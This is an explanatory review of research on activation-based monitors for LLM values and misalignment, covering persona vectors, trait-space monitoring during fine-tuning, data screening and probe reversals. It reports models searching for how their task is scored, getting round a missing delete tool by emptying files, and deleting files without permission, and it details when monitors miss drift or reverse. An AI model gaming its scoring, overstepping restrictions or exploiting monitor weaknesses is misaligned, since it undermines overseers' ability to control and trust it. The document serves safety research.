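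A model's trade-offs can also change without any training. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to a questionnaire about values with their answers to 1,440 questions that forced values into conflict. In the conflicts, benevolence and tradition gained priority in all ten models, while universalism lost priority in eight. Some of this difference may come from comparing ratings with written answers. But when the researchers told a model to argue for or against a value, its priorities moved in the expected direction in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. So even if training sets how a model weighs honesty against kindness in one setting, that weighting may not hold when a user gives the model a different role.

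## What a shared direction would mean for monitoring

A good-versus-bad direction could let developers check a model's values from its activations, without waiting for it to misbehave. A simple monitor would work like this:

1. Choose a layer, a direction and the tokens to read, such as the last token before each reply.
2. Run a fixed set of prompts through the model and record the projections onto the direction, which give a baseline.
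3. Take the same reading from a later version of the model, or from a live conversation.
4. Raise an alarm if the new reading is too far from the baseline.

Suppose the baseline readings average 5, with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm goes off below 3. If the readings follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them will cause a false alarm.

Developers could use such a monitor to track a model during fine-tuning, screen training data, or check whether a deployed model represents its current task as good or bad. The last use is the hardest because the reading has to come from a single conversation rather than an average over many prompts.

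### Tracking drift during fine-tuning

Persona vectors are directions for personality traits such as evil or sycophancy. Chen, Arditi and colleagues build them by prompting a model to adopt different personalities and comparing its activations. They use the vectors to predict and reduce the personality changes that fine-tuning causes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such vectors form early in pretraining and still work after post-training, so developers can choose a direction before fine-tuning starts.

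In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared a persona vector for evil with a monitor that tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. They built each trait's direction from system prompts that told the model to show the trait or its opposite. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. A small statistical model used these seven numbers to predict the rate of emergent misalignment and raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

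They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, which contained risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning that their measured misalignment rate exceeded 6%. The results included:

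| Monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Main axis of drift | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Total change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three dangerous checkpoints score 9, 7 and 4 and two safe ones score 5 and 2, the dangerous checkpoint scores higher in five of the six dangerous-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

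AUROC doesn't depend on where developers set the alarm threshold. The persona vector and the main axis of drift have the same AUROC, but the first raises many false alarms and the second misses many dangerous checkpoints.

Nearly half of the test checkpoints were dangerous, but false alarms matter more when danger is rare. At the published rates, if only 100 of 10,000 checkpoints were dangerous, the seven-trait monitor would catch about 98 and raise about 198 false alarms. The persona vector would catch about 96 and raise more than 2,500 false alarms. The estimate of 198 may be too pessimistic, because all five of the seven-trait monitor's false alarms in the test came from runs that later became dangerous.

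### Is the drift towards "bad"?

The main axis of drift looks like a candidate for a general good-versus-bad direction. It explained 78.6% of the variation in how the calibration runs moved through the seven-trait space. Movement along it was mostly a drop in harmlessness and helpfulness and a rise in power-seeking.

However, in Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, only less far. Distance along the axis isn't a reliable guide either, since two Llama runs moved about equally far but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Those runs could be distinguished using all seven readings. Movement along the axis therefore seems to reflect fine-tuning in general, and the monitor needs the other readings to identify harmful fine-tuning.

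Nghiem and colleagues also tested directions for seven traits unrelated to alignment, such as formality, humour and verbosity. A monitor built on these missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and one built on random directions missed 43.9%. The original monitor's success therefore depends on which traits it tracks, not just how many.

In another control, they trained separate models on dangerous and harmless answers to the same prompts about extreme sports. In Llama, training on the harmless answers moved activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, but the monitor predicted a misalignment rate only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones. This is good evidence that it responds to the content of the training data and not only to how far activations move.

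The monitor rarely gives early warning. Across 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the measured misalignment rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint as the crossing in 16, and after it in four. The monitor is mainly a quick way to decide when to run slower tests of behaviour.

The monitor also needs recalibration when the training setup changes. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on models trained with LoRA. When they updated all the weights instead, it still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of at least 0.92, but it missed more than a fifth of the dangerous ones at the old threshold. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when they applied it unchanged to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 16.4% of them after they recalibrated it on that model. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration didn't fix this.

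### When activations and answers disagree

An internal monitor is most useful when it detects a change that behavioural tests miss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports such a case, found using the trait-space code. Kaplan fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal readings and the answers changed together as the share rose.

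Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers. As the harmful share of its training data rose, its internal readings also moved steadily, and with reasoning switched off, its answers became steadily worse. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%.

Kaplan concludes that the drift was present all along and that reasoning kept it out of the answers. The trait-space method reads the last token before the reply, so it may measure the model's tendencies before it reasons. If so, an alarm would be correct for a developer who plans to switch reasoning off to save money, but it would overstate the change users see if the developer always leaves reasoning on.

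### Screening training data

A developer could screen data before training by projecting each proposed answer and the model's own answer to the same prompt onto the direction, then flagging examples where the two projections differ widely. This would catch a dataset full of cruel answers if the direction separates cruel answers from kind ones. It might not catch wrong answers in a neutral tone, such as the bad medical advice that causes emergent misalignment, unless the model represents them as wrong.

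*CANARY* (2026) runs a set of prompts through the model and looks for changes in its activations that indicate harmful training data, without needing examples labelled good or bad. The alarm threshold is two standard deviations above the average score for clean training. When 5% of the data was harmful, the score crossed the threshold at the first available checkpoint, while clean training stayed below it. Kaplan reports the study's claim that the model's answers show no sign of harmful data when less than 7.5% of the data is harmful, so activations may reveal small amounts of bad data that tests of behaviour would miss.

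The method worked less well with a rank-4 LoRA, where its AUROC was about 0.83. It also detects bad data only after the model has trained on some of it, so developers would have to do a trial training run and discard the resulting model if the method flagged the data.

### Reading a deployed model

Google has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their development on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They detect only this kind of misuse and don't measure whether the model represents a request as good or bad.

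Anthropic used a broader set of internal readings while training Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Researchers chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking, unsafe behaviour and distress. They sampled post-training transcripts and flagged those where a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Another Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts so that the researchers could discard those where, for example, the model was only reading about deception or writing a deceptive character.

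In one flagged transcript, the model searched a file system for information about how its task would be scored while a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral. Signs of negative emotion also helped Anthropic find and fix badly framed training tasks. Of these uses, that one is the closest to monitoring a general good-versus-bad direction.

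*The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests monitoring deployed models by measuring how far they have drifted from their default persona. This measurement would detect a change in persona but would not identify the new persona's preferences.

A deployed model's emotions seem to be an unreliable guide to its attitude to a task. Anthropic had found that emotion vectors predicted which of 64 activities Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred. The Mythos Preview card repeats the comparison with 3,600 tasks and four Claude models. The correlation between a task's emotional valence and the model's preference for it ranged from −0.14 to +0.22. Preference correlated more strongly with arousal, or emotional intensity (+0.35 to +0.43). Anthropic suggests that many of the preferred tasks involve hard problems or people in difficulty. For example, a model might choose to help someone interpret a sick dog's blood test without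 representing the situation as pleasant.

### When a high score means approval of harm

Gilg and colleagues' preference vector tracks preferences more closely than valence does, but it depends on the model's current persona. Under the evil persona, its ranking of harmful and benign replies reversed, so a monitor that treated high scores as safe would have marked cruel replies as safe. Gilg and colleagues point out that deception probes face a similar risk, because developers train them on certain characters but may need them to catch deception by very different ones.

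Even a conversation can reverse a probe's scores. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, false answers scored higher than true ones. A direction separating ethical from unethical answers reversed in the same way.

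The first probe may have measured which answer the situation called for and not which was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new one that also had to work on opposite day. They measured how well it separated the answers by their margin:

margin = Σ [ score of true answer − score of false answer ]

If the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false one scores −1, that question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1, the question adds −2, because the probe now scores the false answer higher than the true one.

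This happened in two conversations, one where the model discusses its own consciousness and one where it talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation but stayed fairly steady for general science questions. The model's answers changed in much the same way, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

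A developer might check a monitor during a conversation by inserting a few questions with known answers. These results suggest that the probe would pass a check based on stock science questions even when it had reversed on the subject under discussion, so the check would need questions about that subject.

Role-playing seems to explain the reversals better than a lasting change in the model's knowledge. When two copies of the model argued over whether they were conscious, the readings switched with each change of speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so the problem could grow with model size.

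Readings may also depend on where in the conversation they are taken. Lampinen and colleagues took theirs from the model's own answer, while Sturgeon and colleagues took theirs from claims in the user's turn and found that training a model to play historical figures hardly changed the readings. Taking a reading from a claim before the model responds might therefore give a steadier measure of truth, though the two studies changed the model's role in different ways.

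Measuring the separate harmfulness signal could help interpret a high preference score. If both are high, the current persona probably favours something harmful. This works only if the harmfulness signal stays fixed when the persona changes. The ethics direction reversed on opposite day, which is a reason to check.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

A shared direction would also make a monitor's alarms less specific. Gilg and colleagues' vector gives low scores to false statements as well as disliked tasks, and Han and colleagues' functional welfare axis responds to wrong answers and failing attempts. If one direction covers all of these, a developer can't tell from a low score alone whether the model is lying, doing work it would rather avoid, or stuck on a bug.

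Failed tasks could easily cause most of the alarms from a monitor for negative valence. In one Mythos Preview transcript, a tool returned no output 847 times in a row, and activation of the "desperate" vector gradually rose as the model tried increasingly strange workarounds. For a later model, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes negative emotion in deployment almost entirely to failed tasks. That finding is about the emotion the model expresses, not its activations, but the monitor would probably go off in many of the same conversations. It might also go off when a user is upset, because the emotion vectors respond to the feelings of any character in the text.

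A monitor that flags low valence might miss some dangerous actions. In an early version of Mythos Preview, activation of positive emotion vectors rose before destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering with "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made the model deliberate less and take more of these actions, while steering with negative emotion vectors had the opposite effect. Anthropic suggests that positive emotion pushes the model to act at once.

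Additional readings could narrow down the cause:

| Possible cause of a low score | Additional reading | Where to take it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A truth probe trained on several kinds of truth and lying | End of the statement |
| Disliked task | The preference vector | The task's own tokens |
| Failing attempt | The value axis | The model's reply, as work proceeds |
| Harmful request | The harmfulness direction | End of the user's instruction |

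These overlapping readings can still be useful if they respond to each cause by different amounts. Suppose the general direction reads t + p + s, where t, p and s stand for truth, preference and success, and an imperfect truth probe reads 0.9t + 0.3p. A drop of 3 in any one of them lowers the general reading by 3. The truth probe's reading falls by 2.7 for a false statement, by 0.9 for a disliked task and not at all for a failing attempt, so the two readings together can identify a single cause. If several causes can occur together, the developer needs a third reading, because two numbers can't determine three unknowns.

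Token order also helps, because these models process text from left to right and a reply can't change the activations at earlier tokens. A low score on the task's tokens therefore can't result from the model failing at the task later in its reply, although an earlier failure in the conversation could still affect the score.

To test whether a set of readings separates the causes, researchers would need cases that are good in one way and bad in another, such as true statements made during a disliked task and failed attempts at a favourite one. They could then report a false-alarm rate for each kind of case. If an alarm for false statements went off on 2% of ordinary true statements but 40% of true statements made during disliked tasks, it would be measuring preference as well as truth, and a single average rate could hide this.
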